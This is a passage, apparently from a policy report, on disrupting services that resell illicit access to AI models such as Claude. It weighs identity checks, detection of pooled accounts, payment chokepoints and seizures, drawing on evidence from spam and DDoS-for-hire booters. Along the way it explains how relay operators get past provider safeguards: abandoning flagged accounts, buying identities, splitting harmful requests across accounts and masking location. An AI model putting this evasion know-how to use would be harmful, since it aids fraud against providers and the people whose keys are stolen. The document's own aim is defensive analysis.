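*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) studied Google accounts that merchants had verified with a phone number. The researchers bought 4,695 of them and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants were getting numbers from free internet phone services, which removed most of the intended cost of verification, and account prices fell by 30% to 40%. Prices stayed down until Google penalised the phone carriers that merchants abused most. The later review's figure of a 30% to 40% increase may be too low, because a full recovery would be a rise of 43% to 67% from the lowest point. A rise that large would add to the losses of a free-credit relay that pays $7 an account.

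Providers can also remove the AI access that makes a fraudulent account valuable. Google has excluded Gemini use from its $300 cloud trial credit since March 2026, so a new account opened for that credit gives a relay no Gemini use. Patel (2026), a new Azure customer, described in *Free trials get $200 but have a 0-quota limit on LLMs* having $200 of credit but no permission to run a language model. Patel wanted to learn how to use the platform, so the restriction blocked the kind of person free trials are meant for. Upgrading to a paid account reportedly unlocks the models and preserves the credit, so the remaining obstacle for a fraudster is finding an acceptable payment card.

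Kirk also recommends passkeys, which let people log in by approving the login on a device instead of entering a password. Kirk says Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. This is weak evidence that passkeys stop bulk registration, since fraudsters may prefer the many services that don't require them.

### Anthropic's identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced photo ID and selfie checks, which go further than requiring a phone number. According to Qian, certain uses of the product or signs of abuse can trigger them. Anthropic had already restricted customers in China, and in September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate.

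Qian argues that each new control has created a trade in evading it. Phone checks brought business to suppliers of phone numbers, and identity checks do the same for people who recruit strangers to pass them. Those strangers may be harmed long after the AI account has closed, because someone can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and the strangers may be blamed. A similar trade arose earlier around Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's eyes to confirm they were human. Merchants obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

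Customers have to pay for this trade, so it doesn't prove that the checks fail. Qian herself says that blocking access raises its cost. An identity costs $30, six times Anthropic's $5 starting credit, so nobody would buy one just to collect the credit. It also costs more than three times what a relay keeps from selling a $100 credit.

Identity checks raise k much less when each account supplies more use. If a $200 subscription supplies $2,000 of use in a month, spending $30 on an identity raises k only from 10 cents to 11.5 cents. The $30 figure is also uncertain, because buying an eye scan is different from hiring someone to pose with a passport. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* reports that replacement Claude accounts cost $7 to $20 and that their sellers use bought identity documents. If that is right, an identity can cost far less than $30.

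Checking only some accounts limits the effect further, because an operator can abandon any account that Anthropic asks them to verify. If Anthropic checked one in ten new accounts before the operator had used any credit, and the operator abandoned every account checked, a usable account would cost $7.78 instead of $7. Checking everyone who claims free credit would cost fraudsters much more, but honest newcomers would have to pass the check too.

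Those newcomers would have to trust the company, and any contractor it uses, with images of their face and passport. If the images were stolen, they couldn't change their face the way they could change a password. Some people lack suitable documents, and others have good reasons not to attach their legal name to a record of what they ask a chatbot. A provider that only wants to stop free-credit farming can avoid these problems by giving unverified accounts less credit. Identity checks are easier to justify for large accounts, where they also help investigators identify suspects.

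No clear evidence yet shows that the checks have raised relay prices. Qian, writing after the checks began, still found access at about 10% of the official price, and in September Poison Claude advertised access at 5% to 15%. Neither figure comes from tracking the same sellers before and after April, so a modest increase could have been missed. Relays could also have kept their prices the same but supplied cheaper models.

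### Finding pooled accounts

A provider that detects a pool of accounts can close it, which shortens d for all of them at once. Its terms of service usually allow this. Hou and colleagues found that 58 of the 62 AI services whose terms they could read explicitly prohibited at least one practice that relays of free access depend on. Fifty restricted resale or other redistribution, and 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. To close a whole pool, the provider still has to work out which accounts belong together.

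A relay makes this difficult because the provider sees the relay's network address instead of the customer's. Qian discusses Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to look for patterns across many conversations. Clio helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. A relay's customers may be strangers working on unrelated tasks, so their prompts have much less in common. Someone who divides a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts is even harder to find.

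Closing a pool of accounts costs the operator only the unused credit or subscription time. Suppose a relay operator holds 1,000 accounts that cost $7 each and has used half the credit. If the provider closes them all, the operator loses $3,500. If the provider waits until 90% of the credit is gone, the operator loses $700. Detection should therefore focus on the first hours after registration, but that is when the provider knows least about a customer and is most likely to make a mistake.

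Location can be a misleading signal. Qian notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person of any country in April 2026, which suggests that many users elsewhere were connecting through it. A provider that treated all traffic from Singapore as suspicious would catch some relays but also penalize people who live there. Offices and universities can also look like account pools, since many people share one connection. Asking these users for further checks or temporarily lowering their limits does less harm than closing their accounts, and a quick appeal process would help those the provider wrongly bans.

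### Limits on using subscriptions in other programs

A provider can also restrict flat-rate subscriptions to its own programs. Relays that exploit these subscriptions then get less use from each one, or none.

*Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* gives a detailed but poorly documented history of Anthropic's restrictions. The post says that on 9 January 2026 Anthropic began requiring its coding program, Claude Code, to prove that requests came from the genuine software. Resellers had been connecting subscriptions to their own programs. A leak briefly let some of them return in March, and Anthropic responded by charging separately for use through outside programs. In April it reportedly cut off 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, which the post calls the largest subscription-sharing tool.

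Separate charges could be more effective than the technical check. If Anthropic bills the relay's use at list price, k rises from the 10 cents in the subscription example to $1, which is about seven times the usual relay price. The operator would have to find another source, such as stolen keys or free credits, or sell a cheaper model under Claude's name.

The post claims that the January change cost one relay, PackyCode, 60% to 80% of its revenue. This is unconfirmed and should not go into an estimate of what such a restriction achieves. The post provides no accounts or statement from the business. It says in one passage that the fall happened within a month and in another that it happened within two weeks, and in a third it applies the same percentages to a second relay, AnyRouter. A relay that depended entirely on subscriptions could lose that much, but the figure would cover only one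 seller, whose customers may have moved to others.

The post also overstates the effect when it calls this way of supplying relays "effectively dead". Qian's later article still lists splitting $200 plans among several users as a source of cheap access, and 1 yuan per official dollar was still the usual price. An operator can share a plan through the official program, but that is harder to sell to developers who want to build Claude into other software.

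These restrictions also affect subscribers who don't share their accounts but prefer another program. They may have to change tools or pay per token, which can cost heavy users many times the subscription price. Anthropic earns more when they pay per token, so it has a commercial reason for the policy as well as a security one. A provider that wants to target only resale could let each subscriber register one outside program and apply the plan's normal limits to it. This would spare most individual users, but a relay operator with enough subscriptions could register too, so the provider would still need to find the pooled subscriptions.

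## Acting on payments

Even a service with cheap access to models has to collect money from its customers. A payment company that closes the service's account may freeze the balance, which raises f, the share of revenue lost in payment. Some customers won't bother to pay another way, so N, the number of customers, falls too.

### How these services take payment

Sellers who advertise in English commonly take cryptocurrency. ITPro reports that Poison Claude accepts bitcoin, ether, litecoin and two stablecoins, Tether and USD Coin. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep each coin worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The marketplace that Pillar Security studied took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, and the site in the alleged WormGPT leak appeared to take cards through Stripe. Chinese relays charge in yuan through the payment apps WeChat Pay and Alipay. Qian points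 out that their customers therefore don't need the overseas credit card required to pay Anthropic directly.

A seller who wants to take cards without a company like Stripe needs an account with an acquiring bank, which receives the money that a customer's bank sends through Visa or Mastercard. If a customer disputes a payment and the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank bears the loss, so it charges risky businesses more. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) gives typical terms from the early 2010s. An ordinary shop could pay less than 2% of its sales, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction. On a $60 subscription, 10% plus $2 would come to $8. Processors also held back 10% of revenue, as they did with the online pharmacies, so the seller might never receive another $6.

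*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) puts the upfront capital, fees and potential fines for a dedicated high-risk account at $25,000 to $50,000. The invented stolen-key reseller would need three to six months of its $8,200 monthly profit to cover that. A small service is therefore more likely to open an ordinary PayPal or Stripe account and hope that nobody looks closely at what it sells.

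### The three banks behind most spam

The idea that payments are a good chokepoint comes largely from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. They visited the websites and sorted those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software by the programme behind each one. They then placed more than 100 orders and traced 76 of the payments to the banks that received them.

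Those payments went to only 13 banks, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure is a share of spam, not sales, and is based on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its websites, which was true of nearly all the purchases.

Other suppliers were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but a spammer who lost an address could buy another for less than $1. Hosting cost as little as $30 a month. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and Levchenko and colleagues could not find a middleman who would provide one in under five days. A seller who lost an account could also forfeit the money the processor was holding back. The researchers therefore expected closing merchant accounts to hurt spammers more than closing websites, but they had not yet tested this.

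### What happened when brand owners complained

Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon provided a test. A company would buy a counterfeit from a website, use the purchase to identify the seller's bank and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank or stop it from opening merchant accounts. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for two years, during which 429 of their 676 attempted orders went through. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. This table compares what the sellers did after they stopped using a merchant account:

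| Next successful purchase | 185 accounts without complaints | 48 accounts with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| None | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers change banks much more often but hardly changed the share that stopped selling altogether. Changing banks was still expensive, because sellers lost sales while they looked for a new bank and could leave behind more than $1 million.

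Among pirated-software accounts that drew complaints, 38% had no further successful purchase, compared with 18% of those that drew none. For medicines, the figures were 13% and 18%. The samples were small, with only 16 software accounts and 32 medicine accounts drawing complaints, but sellers' comments at the time support the difference. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. One large software company had complained about every programme that sold its products, and complained again whenever a programme found a new bank. The drug companies' complaints were less comprehensive, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

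Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers, which reduced their own sales. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and a few demanded identity documents. After one began demanding documents, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Two software programmes protected themselves more cheaply by no longer selling the products of the company that was complaining. They kept their bank accounts because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products.

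AI companies could probably use the same method against relays that sell access under the names Claude or GPT. A relay could respond by dropping one company's models and keeping the rest, so the companies would do better to complain together. It is less clear who would complain about a chatbot that runs an uncensored open-weight model under its own name. In that case, the payment company would have to enforce its own rules against illegal services.

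### PayPal and the DDoS-for-hire sites

The closest parallel to criminal AI services is the booter, a website that charges customers to flood other websites or people's home connections with traffic until they stop working. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Booters sold subscriptions for $10 to $300 a month to customers with little technical skill. One booter, Asylum Stresser, received 99.4% of its revenue through PayPal.

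Karami and colleagues monitored 23 booters for about six weeks in the spring of 2014, then began reporting their PayPal accounts. They could usually identify an account from the payment page without buying anything, so finding accounts cost little. PayPal investigated and restricted the accounts, and the operators could not withdraw the money in them.

The average life of an account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. The share of time that the booters couldn't take PayPal rose from about 20% before the campaign to 63%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. The study ended about seven weeks after the reports began and had no comparison group, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. But several operators publicly blamed PayPal, including one who had been paying for servers out of pocket.

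Most of the survivors turned to other payment methods such as Bitcoin. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that the switch greatly reduced their number of active customers. The booter Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users ever paid, compared with 15% at Asylum Stresser and 23% at vDOS, which both took PayPal. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of Bitcoin, because Lizard Stresser's owners had just become famous for attacking the PlayStation and Xbox networks and many people may have registered out of curiosity. Still, 42 of its 225 support requests came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

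### How vDOS lost half its revenue

The vDOS records cover a much longer period. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, in *Booted* (2017), analysed the service's leaked database, which showed $597,000 in revenue over two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes their figures for August 2015, when PayPal's action began to have a clear effect:

| | PayPal | Bitcoin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly average before August | $28,500 | About $9,000 | About $37,500 |
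| August 2015 | $16,100 | About $15,300 | About $31,400 |

Bitcoin initially replaced half of the lost PayPal income, and total revenue fell by only about 16%. vDOS then found other companies to process card payments, which brought in $18,167 in September. These companies soon closed its accounts too, probably because they learned what it was selling, and by the following June card income had fallen to $1,700. In the last full month on record, vDOS took in just over $20,000, less than half of its $42,000 peak. Most of this decline came after August, so an evaluation covering only the first month would have missed most of it.

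*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal and similar companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, so the growth in Bitcoin payments probably came mainly from new customers. Attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although some attack records are missing.

The database can't show whether the customers who left vDOS gave up or went to another booter. It is also uncertain whether PayPal caused the whole decline, because there was no similar service that PayPal left alone to compare it with. The revenue figures count what customers paid, including any money that PayPal froze before the owners could withdraw it, so the owners' income may have fallen by less than half.

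vDOS survived the loss because it had very low costs and nearly all its revenue was profit. It closed in September 2016, when police arrested its alleged operators. A business like the RX-Promotion pharmacy programme, which kept only 16% of its revenue as profit, would have had much less room. PayPal also has to keep looking for new accounts. Radware's *Putinstresser.eu, a Simple and Powerful Booter and Stresser Service* describes another booter that listed PayPal among its payment options, along with Bitcoin and items from a video game.

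### What similar pressure would cost an AI reseller

Suppose the invented stolen-key reseller takes all its payments through PayPal, which charges a 3% fee. It withdraws its balance every day, so it loses one day's revenue whenever PayPal freezes an account. If accounts last 7.8 days, as the booters' did at first, it loses 13% of its revenue to freezes and f is 16%. If they last 3.1 days, it loses 33% and f is 36%. Monthly profit falls from about $7,500 to $5,100, even if no customers leave.

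The reseller could stop using PayPal and accept only cryptocurrency. If that costs 1% in fees, the reseller would be better off as long as at least 126 of its 200 customers stayed. Many booters kept opening new PayPal accounts after losing money in old ones, which suggests that they expected to lose many customers by giving up PayPal.

Services with thinner margins are easier to make unprofitable. The relay that pays $7 for each account with a $100 credit loses money once f exceeds 20%. The self-hosted service with 400 customers would lose money if more than 100 of them left, even if cryptocurrency cut its payment losses to 1%.

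This table gives rough estimates for each payment method. No one has published fee figures for AI resellers, so the fees for PayPal, cryptocurrency and the Chinese apps are assumptions:

| Method | Fees | Frozen funds | Lost customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, through a high-risk account | 10% or more, plus up to $2 per payment | 10% of revenue, held for 90 to 180 days | Few |
| PayPal, with accounts lasting 3 days | 3% | 33% of revenue, with daily withdrawals | Some of those who try to pay when no account is working |
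| Cryptocurrency | 1% | Little, if the seller doesn't hold a large balance | Perhaps half of casual buyers, but few experienced criminals |
| WeChat Pay and Alipay | 1% | Unknown, but probably little at present | Few in China, most elsewhere |

The estimate that half of casual buyers would leave comes from vDOS. It may be too high today because buying cryptocurrency has become easier since 2015. It may also be too low, because people who want an AI model for role-play or homework have legal alternatives that vDOS customers who wanted to attack a website lacked.

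Closing PayPal accounts has no effect on customers who already pay in cryptocurrency, as Poison Claude's do. If 80 of a reseller's 200 customers use PayPal and half of those leave when its account is closed, the reseller still has 160. An investigator should therefore find out how a service's customers pay before asking a payment company to act. The payment options on a website don't show this, because a seller may list PayPal but receive almost all payments in Tether.

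Chinese relays are harder to cut off from payments. The companies behind WeChat Pay and Alipay could close a relay's account, but an American AI company has little influence over them. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but Qian says that the Chinese government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, and that small relays usually go unpunished. Larger relays are at greater risk of punishment, so enforcement in China might limit how big a relay can grow without greatly reducing the number of small ones.

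### Freezing stablecoins

The issuer of a stablecoin may be able to block the coins in a particular wallet, whereas no company can freeze a bitcoin payment. The largest recent test involved guarantee markets, which are groups of Telegram channels where vendors sell stolen data, money laundering and other services to scammers. Each market holds deposits from its vendors and uses them to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* reports that the customers pay in Tether, a stablecoin.

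Governments and Telegram have disrupted three of the largest markets since May 2025:

| Date | What happened | Where the trade went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Telegram banned the channels of Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee | Huione sent vendors to Tudou Guarantee, and Xinbi opened new channels |
| Early 2026 | Tudou closed after pressure from Chinese police | Xinbi became the largest market, handling $35 million a day |
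| September 2026 | The US imposed sanctions on Xinbi, obtained a warrant for its Telegram channels and seized $52.8 million | Xinbi said it would move to another stablecoin |

The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) reports that Huione had prepared for trouble by buying 30% of Tudou in December 2024. After Telegram's ban, Tudou's daily inflows rose nearly 70-fold and Xinbi's by about 90%, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services Landscape*. By June 2025, Tudou was receiving as much as Huione had before the ban, according to findings by the analysis company Elliptic reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. This is a better measure than the 70-fold rise, which could still be a small amount of money if Tudou was tiny before.

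Elliptic found that Huione's inflows fell to almost nothing after the ban, while TRM Labs still counted about $30 million a day. The two companies may have assigned some wallets to different businesses. By either estimate, the ban moved a great deal of trade elsewhere without clearly reducing the total.

Acting against the business that handles a market's money did not quickly reduce trade either. On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury moved to designate Huione's parent group a "primary money laundering concern". The group included Huione Pay, a payment service and cryptocurrency exchange that made few identity checks. After the Telegram ban later that month, Huione Pay's inflows rose by 50%, then settled about 10% above their earlier level. Tudou had no wallets of its own, so vendors who moved there still needed Huione Pay.

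Vendors can also change markets on their own. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes a phishing and money-laundering group that left a market called Dabai in April 2026 and was trading on Xinbi by about May.

Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the US government seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets in September with help from Tether's issuer, as one of several measures against Xinbi. The sum was about a day and a half of Xinbi's transactions, but most of the money traded there belonged to vendors and customers, so the loss may have been large compared with the owners' earnings. Only $12 million came from wallets that collected vendors' payments. The other wallets allegedly had links to money laundering and scams.

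Xinbi told users it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult. In a RUSI commentary written before the seizure, he said dozens of similar markets could take Xinbi's place. He argued for regular action by Telegram and stablecoin issuers, since all the markets depend on them.

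An AI reseller has much less money to freeze. The invented stolen-key reseller takes in about $400 a day. If customers paid only in Tether and the reseller moved the money out once a week, a freeze would cost it at most $2,800. One freeze a year would take about 2% of its annual revenue, and the reseller could ask customers to use another currency. A reseller that traded through a guarantee market would also risk its deposit. TRM Labs found that vendors of cybercrime services at Huione typically deposited a few thousand dollars, while money launderers deposited $20,000 to $70,000. Losing a $3,000 deposit would cost the invented reseller about 11 days' profit. Freezes are therefore better suited to markets and money launderers, which hold large balances for many people.

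### Payments that the service makes

When a relay operator buys model access, the AI provider takes the payment, so it can refuse a suspicious card without waiting for PayPal, a stablecoin issuer or the police to act.

Charging in advance stops customers who run up a bill and disappear, but it doesn't stop someone with a stolen card. The cardholder's bank may approve the payment, and the cardholder may dispute it months later, after the relay has used the credit. A provider therefore also needs to limit how much a new customer can buy until the payment looks safe.

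Providers can also check whether the card's billing address matches the bank's records and whether the customer seems to be in the same country. McCoy and colleagues found that sellers of counterfeit software screened customers with similar tools, because disputed payments endangered their merchant accounts. The checks will sometimes reject honest customers who are travelling or have recently moved, so asking for another card does less harm than closing the account.

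A provider can also refuse to accept the same card on many accounts. If this made the free-credit relay spend an extra $1 on a virtual card for each account, its access cost would rise from 7 to 8 cents per official dollar, which would eliminate its profit. The rule would barely affect a relay that shares $200 subscriptions, since $1 is a tiny part of what it pays for each one. None of these checks affects a reseller who uses stolen keys, because the provider charges the victim's genuine card.

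## Acting on sales channels, hosting and operators

A reseller who gets past every payment check still needs somewhere to advertise, a web address that customers can find, and someone to keep the service running. Removing adverts and sales channels makes new customers harder to reach, so the operator has fewer customers (N) or spends more on promotion (F). Seizing web addresses and servers interrupts sales and forces the operator to rebuild. Arrests and lawsuits also raise F and can remove the person who runs the business. Warnings deter buyers, which reduces N.

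The best evidence on all four comes from booters, the DDoS-for-hire websites that PayPal's action hurt. Booters also resemble AI resellers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)* puts the price of a month of unlimited short attacks at about $20. Some booters resell attacks that a larger booter carries out.

### Police action against booters, 2016 to 2018

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks using two sources. The first was records from decoy servers that booters had tried to use for "reflected" attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests in the victim's name and other machines send much larger replies to the victim. The second was the running totals of attacks that about 150 booters displayed on their websites.

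A statistical model then estimated how many reflected attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the trend and the time of year. Attacks fell well below that number five times, and the researchers matched each fall to a publicised event:

| Event | Main cost to sellers | Fall in attacks | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Finding customers | 30% | 13 weeks |
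| UK court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | Greater fear of punishment | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | Rebuilding one large service | 21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | Greater fear of punishment | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Rebuilding several services | 32% | 10 weeks |

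The longest effect, at 13 weeks, followed the loss of a sales channel. HackForums, a large hacking forum, banned booter adverts after its owner spoke to an FBI agent on the phone. A replacement forum had attracted only about 800 members by the time it closed in April 2018. The ban may not explain the whole effect, because police in 13 countries also acted against booters' customers in December 2016, making 34 arrests and cautioning 101 suspects.

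The table overstates the effect of court cases because it leaves out sentences that had no measurable effect. The Mirai sentence also came when other events may have been disrupting the market. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect on attacks.

Webstresser was the largest booter when police seized it. Several smaller booters disappeared at the same time, probably because they had been reselling its attacks, but the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for a month, which the researchers attribute to revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

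The FBI's action in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Reported attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the booters the FBI had taken offline returned under a similar name.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Police tried again on a larger scale four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) has unusually good data on the results because some of the researchers had helped police plan the operation. The researchers ran the warning page shown to anyone who tried to visit a seized booter, so they could count the visitors.

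The first seizures, on 14 December 2022, affected about half of all working booters, and police arrested seven people. The second came on 5 May 2023 and mostly hit booters that had come back from the first:

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new address to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

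Many customers did not follow the booters to their new addresses. The seized addresses had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but two weeks later their replacements were getting about 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a loss of 80% to 90%, although the rounded visit counts imply 75% to 80%. The loss to a typical surviving booter was smaller, because nearly half the booters never reopened. If the survivors were of average size, visits to each fell from about 470 a day to 200, or by somewhat more than half. The May seizures cut visits to the replacement sites by another 70%, but those visits recovered within two weeks, evidently because the remaining customers knew where to find the booters.

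The researchers measured attacks with four sets of data. The last column here follows from the coefficients in their models, which adjust for the trend and the season:

| Source of weekly attack counts | Before December 2022 | After the seizures | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| NETSCOUT, a network security company (UDP attacks, the type booters commonly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
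| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

Attacks recovered within about six weeks. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. The December figures may overstate the seizures' effect, since attacks often fall around Christmas. Two of the sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing.

### Why the larger operation achieved less

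The FBI took seven booters offline in 2018, and attacks stayed low for 10 weeks. Police targeted almost seven times as many in 2022, but the effect lasted only six weeks. The best explanation is that in 2022 police missed the most important booters or failed to keep them offline. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all reported attacks survived both waves, and new small booters made up for much of the loss.

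Operators were also better prepared. Some held spare web addresses, and many used Telegram channels to tell customers where to go next. They moved away from companies that American police can easily reach, and the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

The estimate for 2018 may also overstate what the FBI achieved. The decoy servers showed attacks levelling off, but by March 2019 the booters' own totals were growing again. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to networks of hijacked devices, whose attacks the decoys can't detect. An AI company that measured only the use of stolen keys could similarly overestimate the effect of an intervention if resellers switched to farmed accounts.

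Neither result suggests that repeatedly seizing the same sites will steadily reduce supply. The booters that returned in 2023 had already lost their less committed customers, and their owners had already decided to continue after one seizure. But 23 of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never came back. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their websites and code for sale or looking for freelance work.

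### What losing a website or channel would cost an AI reseller

The invented stolen-key reseller has 200 customers and makes $8,200 a month. Suppose police seize its web address and the site is down for two days. Adding two days to customers' subscriptions, as some booters did, would cost the reseller about $680, and a new address would cost a few dollars. But if half the customers never find the new site, the reseller loses $5,100 a month until it replaces them.

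A seizure costs an operator much more if they can't contact customers afterwards. If police seize the website but leave the Telegram channel open, the operator can recover easily. Removing both at once is better, though customers who connect their own software to a relay have a strong reason to look for its new address, because their programs stop working without it.

Removing a channel also reduces the number of new customers. Suppose a fifth of the reseller's 200 customers leave each month and 40 new ones normally replace them. If the reseller loses its main channel and finds only 20 new customers a month, it has 180 customers after one month, 164 after two and 151 after three. Over those three months it earns about $5,300 less profit. It could avoid this loss by spending more on promotion if another channel accepted its adverts.

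A wholesale supplier is a better target than one of its resellers. Among the seized booters, ten received 97% of the requests sent directly by other software, some of which was probably reselling their attacks. Closing a relay that supplies many AI resellers would interrupt all of them, though a reseller with a second supplier could switch quickly.

Acting on hosting is less effective against a relay. If the hypothetical reseller, which spends $700 a month on hosting, moved to a company that ignores complaints but charges three times as much, its profit would fall by $1,400, or 17%. Tripling the price would ruin a self-hosted service that rents eight H100s for $15,800 a month. A host that tolerated such a customer would have good reason to charge extra, because it would risk losing expensive chips in a police raid.

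In slides about their booter study, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage the servers. The work takes moderate technical skill but is tedious and low-status, so operators may struggle to keep people doing it. AI relays need similar work to replace revoked keys, move between hosts and answer complaints. If disruption added 20 hours of this work a month, and the operator had to pay someone $25 an hour to do it, the disruption would cost the operator $500 a month. That alone would not put the invented reseller out of business, but it might persuade an operator who makes a few hundred dollars a month to stop. Operators who sell AI access may be able to reduce this cost by using the models for some of the maintenance.

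Arrests prevent a particular operator from reopening the next day. Collier and colleagues say it is an open question whether seizures need arrests to be effective. If arrests doubled the hypothetical reseller's monthly risk of losing $25,000 from 2% to 4%, its expected costs would rise by $500 a month, not counting the fear of prison.

### Warning buyers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American victims, with the number of attacks on each set to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, meaning that attacks on British victims had stopped growing.

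British attacks began growing again in August. Vu and colleagues put the cost of the campaign at only a few thousand pounds, which is cheap if the adverts caused the change. That is uncertain mainly because the comparison depends on one other country, whose attacks were already growing faster. The researchers also had to use victims' locations to infer where attackers lived. They report that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-term effects.

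Adverts of this kind mainly reach people who are still looking for a seller. Existing customers don't need to search, so the British result suggests that the growth had come mainly from new customers. Kirk found that some buyers of cheap AI access don't immediately realise they are breaking the provider's terms. An advert could warn them that the seller may be using stolen keys, supplying a cheaper model or keeping their conversations. This would probably work better on hobbyists than on either people planning a crime or developers in countries where the provider doesn't sell.

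Police can also contact buyers directly. In 2015, British officers arrested six customers of the booter Lizard Stresser and visited about 50 other people who had registered with it. Many buyers would be easy to trace, since Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of the recorded visits to seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's location.

Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, the NCA set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who tried to register. The sites received 7,001 visits in two months, peaking at 1,234 in one day, but few after about a week. The agency revealed the trick in March 2023, and members of HackForums warned each other to stay away from such sites.

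The larger purpose was to make buyers suspicious of every new booter, adding to the distrust that already lowers prices in criminal markets. If buyers who valued the invented reseller's service at $60 thought one site in ten was a police decoy, they should offer no more than $54. The reseller's monthly profit would fall by $1,080, and by more if some buyers were too frightened to buy at all. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise legal and ethical questions, including the risk of entrapment. A decoy that only displays a warning avoids most of that risk because it never helps anyone commit a crime.

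### Drug markets and LockBit

Online drug markets recovered about as quickly as booters did. Operation Onymous, a 2014 police operation, closed several of them. Collier and colleagues summarise a 2017 study by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, who found that the number of active dealers fell for around two months. Drug consumption fell less, and the operation had no lasting effect on the trade.

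Publicity about prison sentences may even help such markets. Research by Isak Ladegaard, which Collier and colleagues discuss, found that high-profile sentences appeared to increase drug markets' revenue. Potential customers can learn from news coverage that a market exists, and people who already buy drugs online may care less about legal warnings than teenagers who think booters are legal.

Police have sometimes used displacement to their advantage. When they seized the drug market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its customers moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly monitoring. Police who took over an AI relay could also learn a great deal about its customers. But they would see the private requests of many people who had committed no crime, and while the relay kept running on stolen keys, victims would keep getting the bills.

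LockBit was a criminal group that supplied ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An international police operation disrupted it in February 2024, but Vu and colleagues note that it resurfaced within a week. They cite the campaign as another example of police combining seizures with attempts to influence criminals' behaviour. A group like LockBit needs other criminals to carry out attacks with its software and to trust it with their share of the money. It can restore a website in a week without regaining that trust, just as booters reopened without most of their visitors, so the speed of its return is weak evidence of how badly its reputation was damaged. The number of partners who stayed and the ransoms they brought in would be much better measures.

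### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft used several of these methods on AI resellers when it sued the network it calls Storm-2139. It filed the case against ten unnamed people in a Virginia court in December 2024. A judge allowed it to seize a website that the network depended on, and the court papers became public on 10 January 2025.

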